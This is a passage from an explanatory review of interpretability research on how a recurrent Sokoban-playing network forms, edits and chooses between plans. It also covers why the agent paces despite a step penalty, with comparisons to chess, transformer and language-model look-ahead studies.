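In another experiment, Bush and colleagues used the 200 corridor levels that the network can't solve without thinking steps. They edited the network's memory to represent the agent stepping onto the target at the mouth of the corridor, but didn't edit the information about the box. In the middle layer, this edit had a high success rate in making the agent push the box out of the way instead of onto the target. Changing the agent's planned path therefore also changed what it did with the box, as one would expect if the network fits the parts of its plan together.

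Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether edits also work on ordinary difficult levels. Bush and colleagues had added the same vector whatever the memory already contained. The new method makes the smallest change that brings the probe's score for the chosen direction up to a set value α. If *h* is the memory at a square and *p* the probe's vector for that direction, the score is *h·p*, and the edited memory is

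h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores of the other four answers to zero. They checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly across 24,000 edits on the hard levels.

| Probe | F1 (%) | Average success of edits (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
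| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The researchers calculated the "best case" because edits seemed to fail when they would have got a box stuck, for instance by pushing it against a wall that the box would later have to move away from. They tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. This raised the success rate from 49.3% to 82.5%, but three attempts would raise it anyway. If each had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 87% of the time. The best-case figure therefore doesn't establish that stuck boxes caused the failures. The average is more informative, and it shows that about half of the edits changed a box's direction in levels that nobody had designed for the purpose.

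### Why the agent-direction results differ

Edits to the agent's direction succeeded in over 90% of levels in one study and 7% of cases in the other, probably in large part because the levels differed. In the hand-made levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing what it does with them. In a hard level, the agent usually has to stand on a particular side of a particular box, and a different step would conflict with its plan for the boxes.

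Taufeeque and colleagues found support for this explanation in a toy level with one box and two equally good paths. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When they edited the agent direction on the first step, the agent followed the path they chose. They concluded that the network follows its box plan where it has one and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance.

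Bush and colleagues changed every square of the short route and kept doing so throughout the episode, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square of the agent, box or target. In the smaller edits, the rest of the memory still contained the old plan, which may have overridden the change. When the researchers stopped imposing an inferior plan, the network usually went back to a better one. On a nearly empty board, for example, they controlled the agent's first four steps through the box directions, and on the fifth it switched to a shorter route.

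### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only when given five thinking steps. This number correlated strongly with how well the probes could read the copy's plans. When the probes could predict little about future moves from a copy's memory, the copy gained little from thinking steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes could read the plans well. Copies whose plans improved most between the first and the fifteenth tick also tended to gain more levels.

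This comparison links the plans to the planning effect, but it is weaker evidence than the edits, which link the plans to individual moves. Many abilities improve together early in training, and 50 copies of one network are not independent cases. The probes also had to predict each copy's behaviour, which may become easier as the agent becomes more consistent. Every copy had the same reward scheme, so the comparison can't show whether the step penalty contributed.

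In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, most of the planning effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On hard levels it kept growing until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They speculate that the network became better at judging when to think on medium levels, so forced thinking steps would help less. If they are right, a small planning effect late in training doesn't necessarily mean a network plans less.

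### Other networks and games

The smallest DRC, DRC(1,1), also seems to plan, but not as far ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues' box-direction probe scored 72.3% on it, with good short-term predictions and poorer long-term ones. The network's plans also improved during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC(9,1), which makes one tick per action, and in a DRC(1,9), which makes nine. So planning seems to require neither the combination of three layers and three ticks nor repeated ticks within a single step.

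Plans can also extend beyond the board size used in training. The DRC's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with probes that read the next move from the memory at each square, then combined the probes' outputs. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. It also solved zigzag levels, where the agent has to push boxes through a series of long lanes, up to 15×15. On larger zigzag levels, it got the boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

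Researchers disagree about whether the feed-forward ResNet, which has no memory between steps, plans. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban, while Taufeeque and colleagues accept only that it represents a plan. Their box-direction probe scored 84.5% when it read all the ResNet's layers together, about as well as on the DRC, but no more than 63.9% on any single layer. The plan improved from the early to the middle layers but not from one step to the next.

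This disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. A network that forms and evaluates a plan within one pass through its layers would meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, even if later steps never improved the plan. The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal in their introduction, but they report only probe scores for it, with no edits. The same is true of their results for the DRC(1,1).

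There is less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues describe preliminary probing results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Guez and colleagues list rewards for food, power pills and captured ghosts in their version of the game, but no step penalty. If the agent that Bush and colleagues probed was trained with the same rewards, its plans would be evidence that planning can develop without a step penalty, although the ghosts would still have given it a strong reason to look ahead.

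### How well the evidence meets the three conditions

The evidence that the DRC forms plans in Sokoban is strong. Two groups found information about distant moves in separately trained networks, up to 50 steps ahead on the hard levels. But a plan is a sequence, and a map of arrows shows where each box will go without showing which box goes first. The order often determines whether a level remains solvable. The probe for the next box to move had an F1 of 74.2%, which suggests that the network represents some of the order, but edits based on the probe changed the agent's behaviour only 5.5% of the time.

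The evidence that plans influence actions is also good, at least for box routes. It comes from both hand-made and standard levels, and random vectors had little effect in the layer where edits to box routes worked best.

The evidence is weakest for the condition that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples of plans that change. In some, the network first represents a short route through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it, then a few ticks later represents a longer route that works. In others, the plan sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples.

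Most of these are illustrations from levels the researchers designed, and they don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent never stops trying to put two boxes onto the same target. The network also draws routes from boxes to targets when the agent is missing from the board. Bush and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a general search procedure, but it could equally mean that the network connects boxes to targets without predicting what the agent could do.

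The edit at the mouth of the corridor is better evidence, because a change in one part of the plan led to a suitable change in another. But a learned rule such as "if the agent will need this square, keep boxes off it" could have the same effect without the network predicting how the level would turn out. A representation of how good each candidate plan is would be more direct evidence, but Taufeeque and colleagues looked for one and did not find it.

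## Do these networks search, or do they refine a single plan?

Over several ticks, a network could search by working out alternative plans, comparing them and keeping the best, or it could work out a single plan and repair the parts that fail. The difference matters because, with a step penalty, the shorter of two successful plans earns more reward. A network that never compares plans cannot choose between them when it acts, although training may still have made it tend towards short solutions.

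### The dispute

Bush and colleagues think that the DRC searches. They followed its decoded plans from tick to tick and saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a classical method that explores from both the start and the goal until the two explorations meet, which greatly reduces the number of routes to explore. If a box could go in any of three directions at each of ten steps, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes to explore from one end, but only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 half-routes from both ends. Bush and colleagues suggest that searching in both directions may explain why the DRC rivals networks designed to search only forwards. They describe this part of their work as qualitative because it relies on pictures of plans in selected levels.

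In their 2024 probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They accepted that the network has a plan and improves it, but they could not find the comparison between plans that search requires.

If the network compares plans, its memory might hold a value for each one, so the researchers trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of the return. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer. A probe that read only the average over the board did almost as well. The researchers think both probes were probably counting the squares the agent still had to step on, a number that nearly determines the return. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked whether these probes gave different values to different candidate routes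 and saw no such pattern.

They also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of positions it could examine next and always picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Here, the estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. If the DRC worked in a similar way, it should need many thinking steps on levels where A* examines many positions. The researchers report no correlation, although they mention a weak one in the caption to their plot.

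Neither result is strong evidence against search. A probe can miss a value that the network stores in an unexpected form, and levels that are hard for A* may be easy for a different search method. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the DRC may search with another heuristic. They also saw it change its plan in one level, where the probe first showed a box going down and to the right and later showed it taking another route. But a network that repairs a single plan would also make such a change, and they found no sign of two plans existing at the same time.

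### The channels that hold the plan

To go further, researchers had to work out how the network's weights produce its plans. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered the DRC(3,3) from the probing study. They later retitled the paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dropping the word "search".

Each layer has 32 memory values for every square. Taking the same one of these values from every square gives a map of the board, called a *channel*. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted most of them by what they represent.

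| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
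| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

A strong activation at a square in a "box-down" channel means the network plans to push a box down from that square. A route is a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next. Bush and colleagues' probes had picked up this information by combining several channels, but many can be read on their own. The researchers could redirect the agent's next move in 86% of cases by editing the box-movement channels directly.

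The channels also store some information about order, which a single map of arrows lacks. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps ten to fifty. Suppose one box has to move right from a square, and later another box has to move down from the same square. The "right" arrow is in the short-term channel and suppresses "down" there, while the second box's "down" arrow stays in a long-term channel. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the "down" arrow moves into the short-term channel.

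To find out which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers removed the long-term memory from some of them. They replaced their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. The channels could still react to the board but lost everything they had built up earlier. The success rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers did this to the 59 channels in the first three groups of the table, but by only 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. The number of channels could explain part of this difference, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%.

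The network then turns the plan into a move. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box it pushes. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels select the arrow on the agent's square and spread it over the whole board, where the final layers use it. After the agent moves, the new observation adds activation of the opposite sign at the agent's new position, which deletes the arrow the agent has just followed.

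### How a route grows

The set of weights in a convolution, called a *kernel*, determines how a square's activation affects the squares around it on the next pass. The researchers found kernels with four functions in building a route:

1. **Starting.** The kernels that process the picture of the board mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few squares leading up to each target.
2. **Going straight.** In a box-right channel, one kernel extends the route a square to the right, which continues a route that starts at a box. Another extends it a square to the left, which builds a route backwards from a target.
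3. **Turning.** Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.
4. **Stopping.** Targets and obstacles contribute negative activation, which cancels any activation that spills into their squares.

The paper traces this process in a level with one box and two equally good routes to the target, down then right or right then down. By the second tick, arrows for both routes are visible. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's own square, and the routes are also growing backwards from the target. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the arrows and the turning kernels fill in the corners. By the sixth tick, "down" dominates on the box's square, and the kernels keep extending the route until the eighth. The agent has made only two moves by then, since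 the DRC runs three ticks per move.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as a *transition model*, the part of a planner that predicts what an action leads to. If a box moves right, it arrives on the next square to the right, and the kernel activates that square. The kernels extend each box's route separately, so they predict less than a full simulator, which would return the whole board after the push, with the agent and the other boxes in their new places.

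### How one route wins

In this level the network represents two routes at once, which the probing study could not find. It chooses between them through competition among the short-term channels. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose "down" starts with an activation of 0.52 and "right" with 0.48. At every tick, each direction's new activation is 1.5 times its old one, minus half of the other direction's old one.

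| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.14 | −0.14 |

The lead doubles at each tick, and after five ticks "right" has fallen below zero. These weights are invented, and the real network also keeps activations within a limited range, but the principle is the same. In the level with two equally good routes, "down" wins because its channels happen to strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels.

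The researchers tested this explanation by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then remained active, as expected if the choice depends on those kernels. The long-term channels don't take part in the competition, so the network can keep a plan for later without it interfering with the next move.

The competition developed early in training. In saved copies of the network, the connections between the direction channels were close to zero for the first 10 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the two billion in training, they had the full pattern, with each direction strengthening itself and inhibiting the others. This fits the earlier finding that most of the planning effect appeared within the first 70 million steps.

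Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kinds of channels and route-extending kernels, and most also had the same pattern of competition. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, although all five networks had the same design.

### Backing out of a dead end

Besides extending routes and letting them compete, the network has to abandon a promising route if it leads into a wall and return to an earlier choice, as a classical search program does when it *backtracks*. The kernels that extend routes can also do this, because they pass on negative activation as well as positive.

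The researchers show this in a 20×20 level with a long dead end. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it could turn left, but it continues upwards because going straight is stronger than turning. Further on, it turns a corner and runs into a wall. The wall's square becomes strongly negative, and the kernels pass the negative activation back along the route, square by square, to the junction. There it weakens the "down" arrow, which represents the upward branch because the arrows point opposite to the direction in which the route grows. The left turn can now win the competition, and the route grows left and joins the one coming from the box.

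If the negative activation causes the retreat, removing it should make the network keep the bad route. When the researchers made the activation positive on the squares near the wall, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

They then tried the same edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route lost more than half its activation in a single step and a neighbouring square had just turned negative. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. Negative activation in the short-term channels has other functions, including the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure. The long-term result is good evidence that the mechanism also operates in levels other than the one used to illustrate it.

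The DRC failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. In large versions of the dead-end level, route activations faded with distance, so the network could not extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. To counteract the fading, the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4 instead, the network could not back out of a looping route in the 40×40 level, so route activations evidently have to be strong enough to reach the destination but weak enough for a wall to erase them.

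### Whether this counts as search

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs. The table compares A* with what they found in the DRC.

| Component | A* | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Complete positions | Separate routes for each box, spread across the squares |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Kernels that extend a route by one square |
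| Rule for what to explore next | Steps so far plus estimated steps remaining | Straight before turning, with further preferences that are poorly understood |
| Value used to choose a plan | The length of the path | The strength of the activations along the route |

The value is the most doubtful of the four. In a planner, a value function estimates how good an outcome will be. In the DRC, the strength of a route shows whether it still connects to something useful, because walls weaken it and a link to a target preserves it. The researchers tested whether it also reflects the route's length. They gave the network a starting memory containing two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network completed both and kept the longer one. When the long route was three squares short and the short route two,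 the network kept the shorter one.

In that test, the network preferred the route that was quicker to complete, regardless of its length. It normally chooses short routes because they connect first when every route grows at the same speed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the activations an analogue of a value function, though in the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

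The slides describe search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network's choice between two routes for one box fits that description if connecting first counts as a criterion. It fits less well with the probing study's definition, which requires the network to compare predicted outcomes. The network predicts whether a route will reach the target or hit a wall, but when two routes both reach the target, it doesn't compare the rewards they would earn.

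It is also unclear whether the network searches over solutions to the whole level. A classical program compares complete positions, so it can detect that placing one box first blocks another. The DRC handles each box separately and has no single representation of the board after a series of pushes. It still coordinates the boxes to some extent, as Bush and colleagues' edits at the mouth of the corridor showed, but the kernels described here don't explain how. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet say what makes it switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan the network follows, for no apparent reason. Some of the unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, where coordination is most important.

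The DRC appears to search for routes, but nobody has shown that it searches for complete solutions. The mechanism supports Bush and colleagues' interpretation much more firmly than their pictures did, since routes do grow from both ends and the network does discard the bad ones. The probing study was wrong to doubt that several plans could exist at once. But it makes sense that it didn't find a separate value for each plan, because its probes tested for the network's estimate of the return, while routes compete based on their strength, which doesn't measure return.

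The comparison with A* may have failed for a similar reason. A* examines positions one after another, so it is slow on levels with many promising-looking wrong turns. The DRC extends many routes in parallel, so its time should depend more on how long the routes must be. The probing study found that levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions, which is consistent with this explanation.

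Taufeeque and colleagues also make the larger claim that the DRC is an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained network that pursues a goal of its own by internal optimisation. The evidence for this claim is only as strong as the evidence that route strength works as a value. It shows that the network optimises in a limited way, by selecting routes that reach targets.

### Where the step penalty appears

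Although training penalized the network for every step, the researchers found no term for this penalty in the strength of its routes. The penalty probably affects the network's estimate of the return, but the competition between routes doesn't seem to use that estimate.

The DRC tends to take short routes because of the way its routes grow, so a network with the same mechanism would usually take short routes even if it had never received a step penalty. The agent's efficient routes therefore don't show that the penalty made it plan.

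The penalty could still have helped to create the mechanism. A network that keeps the first route to connect will usually finish sooner, and so incur less penalty, than one that keeps a route at random. However, the discount also rewards finishing sooner, and the convolutions favour this mechanism because they pass information one square at a time. All five networks were trained with the same penalty, so comparing them can't separate its effect from the other two.

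### Look-ahead without a step penalty

Other networks plan ahead, or appear to, even though no reward in their training depended on the number of steps. Most of them learned by *prediction*, meaning that training adjusted their weights to make a given correct answer more probable.

The best-known case from a game is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. It generates training games by playing against itself using an explicit tree search, and its network learns to predict the moves the search favours and the result of the game. This is reinforcement learning in the sense that the program improves through play, but the network learns its moves by imitating the search. There is no step penalty, since a win counts the same whether it takes 20 moves or 80.

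Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this network looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, without the tree search. They selected tactical puzzles with one best line of play that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They then used *activation patching*, replacing some of the network's activations with those from a different input and measuring how the output changed. Patching the activations at the squares where pieces would move later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Blocking the flow of information between two particular squares, by setting a single entry in the network's attention pattern to zero, also had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct move.

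These tests show that the network uses information about future moves, but not that it searches. The patched squares belong to the best line, and a network could represent that line without comparing it with any other. Bush and colleagues also note that the study found look-ahead but did not investigate a wider ability to plan. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) builds on this work by examining how chess networks represent and process information about future positions.

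Look-ahead can also exist in a network without determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, for which Leela's network finds the right move in an intermediate layer but loses it before the output. The researchers repeated the patching and attention tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. As the paper's subtitle puts it, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead, and counting correct moves could underestimate how much it plans internally.

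*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complete mechanism in a much simpler task. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths in binary trees. Given a list of connections and a goal, it learned to predict the correct path from the root, one node at a time. The researchers found that the network works backwards from the goal, climbing from each node to its parent in successive layers, and supported this account by intervening on the network.

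Working backwards makes this task easy. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so there is a single path from the goal to the root and no alternatives to compare. The network looks ahead before choosing its first branch, but it doesn't need to search. Bush and colleagues describe this as a much simpler form of reasoning than planning in Sokoban.

The evidence from mazes is less clear. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers trained on mazes develop an internal map of them, but a map of where the agent could go is not a plan for where it will go. Taufeeque and colleagues note that studies of this kind identify what a network represents without working out the algorithm it uses. They also cite *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes With Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues,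 2024), which argues that networks designed to solve larger mazes by computing for longer fail to learn a correct algorithm. Extra ticks therefore don't always lead to a sound planning method.

Language models can also plan ahead within a text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible final words for that line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or inserted another, the model often wrote a different line that led naturally to the new ending, which shows that the planned word influenced the words before it.

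The model sometimes represented more than one possible rhyme, which brings it closer to search than a network that follows a single plan. But this doesn't show that it worked out where each rhyme would lead and compared the results. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that this study's explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers tested, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) found evidence that language models also anticipate later steps in simple block-stacking problems.

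Claude 3.5 Haiku is a less clear-cut case than the tree transformer, because Anthropic trained it further after it had learned to predict text. But planning rhymes would help even a model trained only to predict text, since it can better predict a poet's next word if it can work out which rhyme the poet is heading for.

A network can therefore learn to compute ahead without a step penalty. The tree transformer is the clearest example, since it learned only by predicting correct paths. In all these cases, though, the training examples encouraged foresight. Leela's network imitated a search program, the tree transformer's paths were complete solutions, and language models learn from text by people who often knew how their sentences would end. A Sokoban agent has no such examples to imitate, so it has to discover far-sighted moves through its own rewards. A step penalty could still make that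 discovery more or less likely.

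## Why does the Sokoban agent pace when every step costs it reward?

An agent that walks off and comes back without touching a box may be giving up reward for extra ticks of computation that improve its plan, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues inferred. But an imperfectly trained network may also walk in circles by accident.

### When the agent paces

In their probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the trained DRC(3,3) on the medium validation levels and recorded every cycle, meaning a sequence of moves that returned the game to an earlier state. After merging overlapping cycles, they had 13,702, or about one for every four levels if they used all 50,000 in the set. Most cycles began in the first five steps of an episode. According to the slides for their 2026 talk, the median starting step was 4 and the mean was 8.3.

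This timing makes sense if pacing gives the network time to plan. At the start, the network's memory holds little of a plan. Routes grow by only a few squares per tick, so the six extra ticks from a two-step cycle can make a real difference to a long route. The agent sees the whole board from the first step, so it can't be pacing to look around.

The agent's plans, as measured by the box-direction probe, were also worse where it paced. At the start of a cycle the probe's F1 was 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at similar moments in levels where the agent didn't pace. The plans improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step versus 0.60. Another version of the paper gives 1.40 and 0.84, nearly the same ratio.

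The plan improves faster during pacing partly because a poor plan has more room to improve. A plan at 51.1% is 48.9 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 points closes 2.0% of that gap. For the better plans, a gain of 0.60 points closes 1.9%. So the agent paces when its plan is poor, but a step of pacing doesn't seem to improve the plan more than any other step would. This is expected, since every action brings the same three ticks. The advantage of pacing is that the agent gets these ticks before it commits to a push.

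### Replacing the cycles with thinking steps

If the agent paces to get more ticks of computation, thinking steps should work just as well. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start of each episode, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In the smaller DRC(1,1), which also paces, about 60% disappeared. The researchers suggest that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental.

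They also replaced individual cycles of N steps with N thinking steps, given when the agent was about to start the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long, so the match often covered a large part of the level.

When thinking steps replaced a cycle, the agent did not start another cycle in the next N steps in 82.4% of cases. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *Pacing Outside the Box* that the network uses its cycles to plan. After a real cycle, the next N steps were free of cycles 98.8% of the time, so thinking steps are a good but imperfect substitute for pacing. A stricter test would prevent the agent from walking the cycle and give it no extra ticks. If it then made worse pushes, one could attribute the difference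 to the missing ticks.

These results also fit another explanation, that the agent may set off with an incomplete plan, change it on the way and turn back. It did something similar in the toy level with two equally good paths. Thinking steps would remove these cycles too, because the network could settle on a path before moving. If this explanation is right, the cycles result from moving too early, and training need not have favoured pacing at all.

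The researchers also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, but its F1 was only 31.0%. Always answering "yes" would score 12.8%, which implies that about 7% of the test steps belonged to cycles. The network therefore doesn't seem to represent clearly whether it is pacing. This fits an agent that changes its mind, but an agent could also learn to pace when its plan is weak without representing that it is pacing.

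Taufeeque and colleagues cite the ResNet as evidence that training could have removed the DRC's cycles if they were harmful. The ResNet has no memory, so a cycle would trap it, and after training it almost never cycles. But the comparison is loose, because a trapped ResNet fails the level, while a two-step cycle reduces the DRC's discounted reward by about 0.45 on a 30-step level. Training could easily remove the ResNet's cycles but leave some of the DRC's.

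### Thinking steps and greedy pushes

The extra time seems to help mainly by making the agent less greedy. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them. With the thinking steps, the agent placed the first three boxes later, the first by about four steps on average, but placed the fourth sooner.

The researchers think that in many levels the agent must have used the forced waiting to find a better solution. Waiting could help just by preventing a disastrous move at the very start, but even without thinking steps, the agent took more than six steps on average to place its first box. In one of their examples, the agent without thinking steps moves one box a square to the right, then blocks a second box while pushing a third towards its target. After six thinking steps, it pushes the third box into place first and leaves room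 for the second.

The researchers attribute the greed to the step penalty and the discount together, but the arithmetic suggests that the discount is responsible. Placing a box at step 6 instead of step 10 adds 0.10 to the discounted return, with or without the penalty. Ignoring the other box rewards, failing a level that would have taken 30 steps loses 5.3 with the penalty and 4.0 without it. The early push is therefore worthwhile if it raises the risk of failure by less than 1.8 percentage points with the penalty, or 2.4 points without it. So the penalty makes greed slightly less attractive, unless the early push also shortens the whole solution. The network probably kept making greedy pushes because they seldom caused it to fail in training. It solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, which come from the same generator as its training levels.

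### What pacing costs in Sokoban

The paper's figures make it possible to estimate when pacing increases the agent's return. Six thinking steps raised the network's success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to about 81.3%. The researchers did not apply the step penalty to these steps. About half of all levels ended with exactly the same return as before, which could hardly have happened if the agent had first lost 0.6 in penalties.

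Suppose the agent had to pace for the six steps and take the penalty for each one. Its average return on medium levels was 4.52, which implies that its solutions took about 50 steps if a failed episode runs for 120 steps and places two boxes. Without discounting, pacing for six steps on every level would then raise the average return by about 0.4, because the few extra successes add more reward than the penalties take away.

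The network learned from discounted returns, though, and with γ = 0.97 the result reverses. By the break-even rule, six steps are worthwhile only if they multiply the success rate by at least 0.97⁻⁶ = 1.20, but the actual factor was 81.3/76.6 = 1.06. Pacing for six steps on every medium level would lower the discounted return by about 0.26, even before counting the delay to the box rewards. The time limit hardly changes this, because even with the shortest limit used in training, the penalties avoided when a failed episode ends are worth only 0.21 when discounted to the start.

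Pacing can still increase the agent's return if it helps solve levels the agent would otherwise fail. When six extra steps turn a failure into a 50-step solution, they add about 2.4 to the return. On a level of the same length that the agent would have solved anyway, they subtract 0.49. The gain from one rescued level therefore offsets the loss from about five levels where pacing was unnecessary.

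| Steps of pacing | Extra ticks | Required relative rise in success | Wasted attempts that one rescue pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.3% | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 13.0% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 18 | 20.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 35.6% | 2.8 |

The single-step case is for an agent that can stand still, since a walking cycle takes at least two steps. The network solved 6.9% of the medium levels only with six thinking steps, 2.2% only without them, and 74.4% either way. The extra steps therefore helped on one level for about every eleven that the network solved either way, which is too few to justify pacing everywhere. An agent that paced only where its plan was poor could do much better, and the probe results suggest that the DRC paces in roughly those places.

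Thinking can also increase the return by shortening the solution. After six thinking steps, the network solved 19% of levels with a better return and 5% with a worse one. But some of the improvement comes from thinking steps, which carry no penalty, replacing penalized steps that the agent would otherwise have taken. In one example, the agent normally walks back and forth several times before its first push, but with thinking steps it goes straight to a box.

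The 4.7-point gain doesn't measure the full value of thinking, because the network could already pace in the baseline without thinking steps. The gain comes on top of any benefit from that pacing. If an agent has learned to pace about as much as is worthwhile, added thinking steps should fall below the break-even point, as these do.

### Making it cheaper to stand still

The original agent can only move. To test whether it paces to gain time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks with a fifth action that does nothing. The penalty was still 0.1 for each move, and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for doing nothing, depending on the version. They trained the networks for 800 million steps, using three random seeds. If a network paces to gain ticks, it should switch to doing nothing when that has a smaller penalty.

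The networks switched from pacing to the do-nothing action, and used it more when its penalty was smaller. The total number of steps spent in cycles stayed roughly constant, counting do-nothing actions as cycles because they also leave the game where it was. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%.

The constant total is puzzling at first, because an agent that maximises reward should think at least as much when thinking loses it less reward, and should think more on levels where thinking had just fallen short of being worthwhile. But halving the step penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the loss from waiting by less than half, because waiting also delays all later rewards. If a level is worth V to the agent at some moment, waiting one step loses it the penalty plus (1 − γ)V. For a 30-step solution with the boxes placed at even intervals, V is about 4.3 and the loss from delay is 0.13,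 so the total loss per step falls from 0.23 to 0.18, or by about a fifth. On a 50-step level, where V is lower, it falls by a little over a third.

Extra thinking may also have stopped helping. In the original network, success peaked at about six thinking steps and was slightly lower at sixteen. If the new networks already got most of the useful computation by pacing, a smaller penalty for thinking would lead them to stop pacing but give them little reason to think for longer.

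Chance is another possible explanation. The experiment used only three seeds, and the researchers describe their training implementation as less stable than the original, with large error bars and pronounced oscillations, so they could have missed a modest rise in the total. The networks had also trained for only 40% of the original two billion steps, so their use of the new action may still have been changing.

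The drop in success makes the total still harder to interpret. A failed episode usually runs until the time limit, which gives the agent many more steps to wander in circles. If 40% of episodes fail instead of 30%, the number of cycle steps should go up even if the agent thinks no more than before. Weaker networks may also walk more accidental cycles, as the DRC(1,1) seems to. The total could therefore stay constant even if useful thinking fell, because aimless cycling rose.

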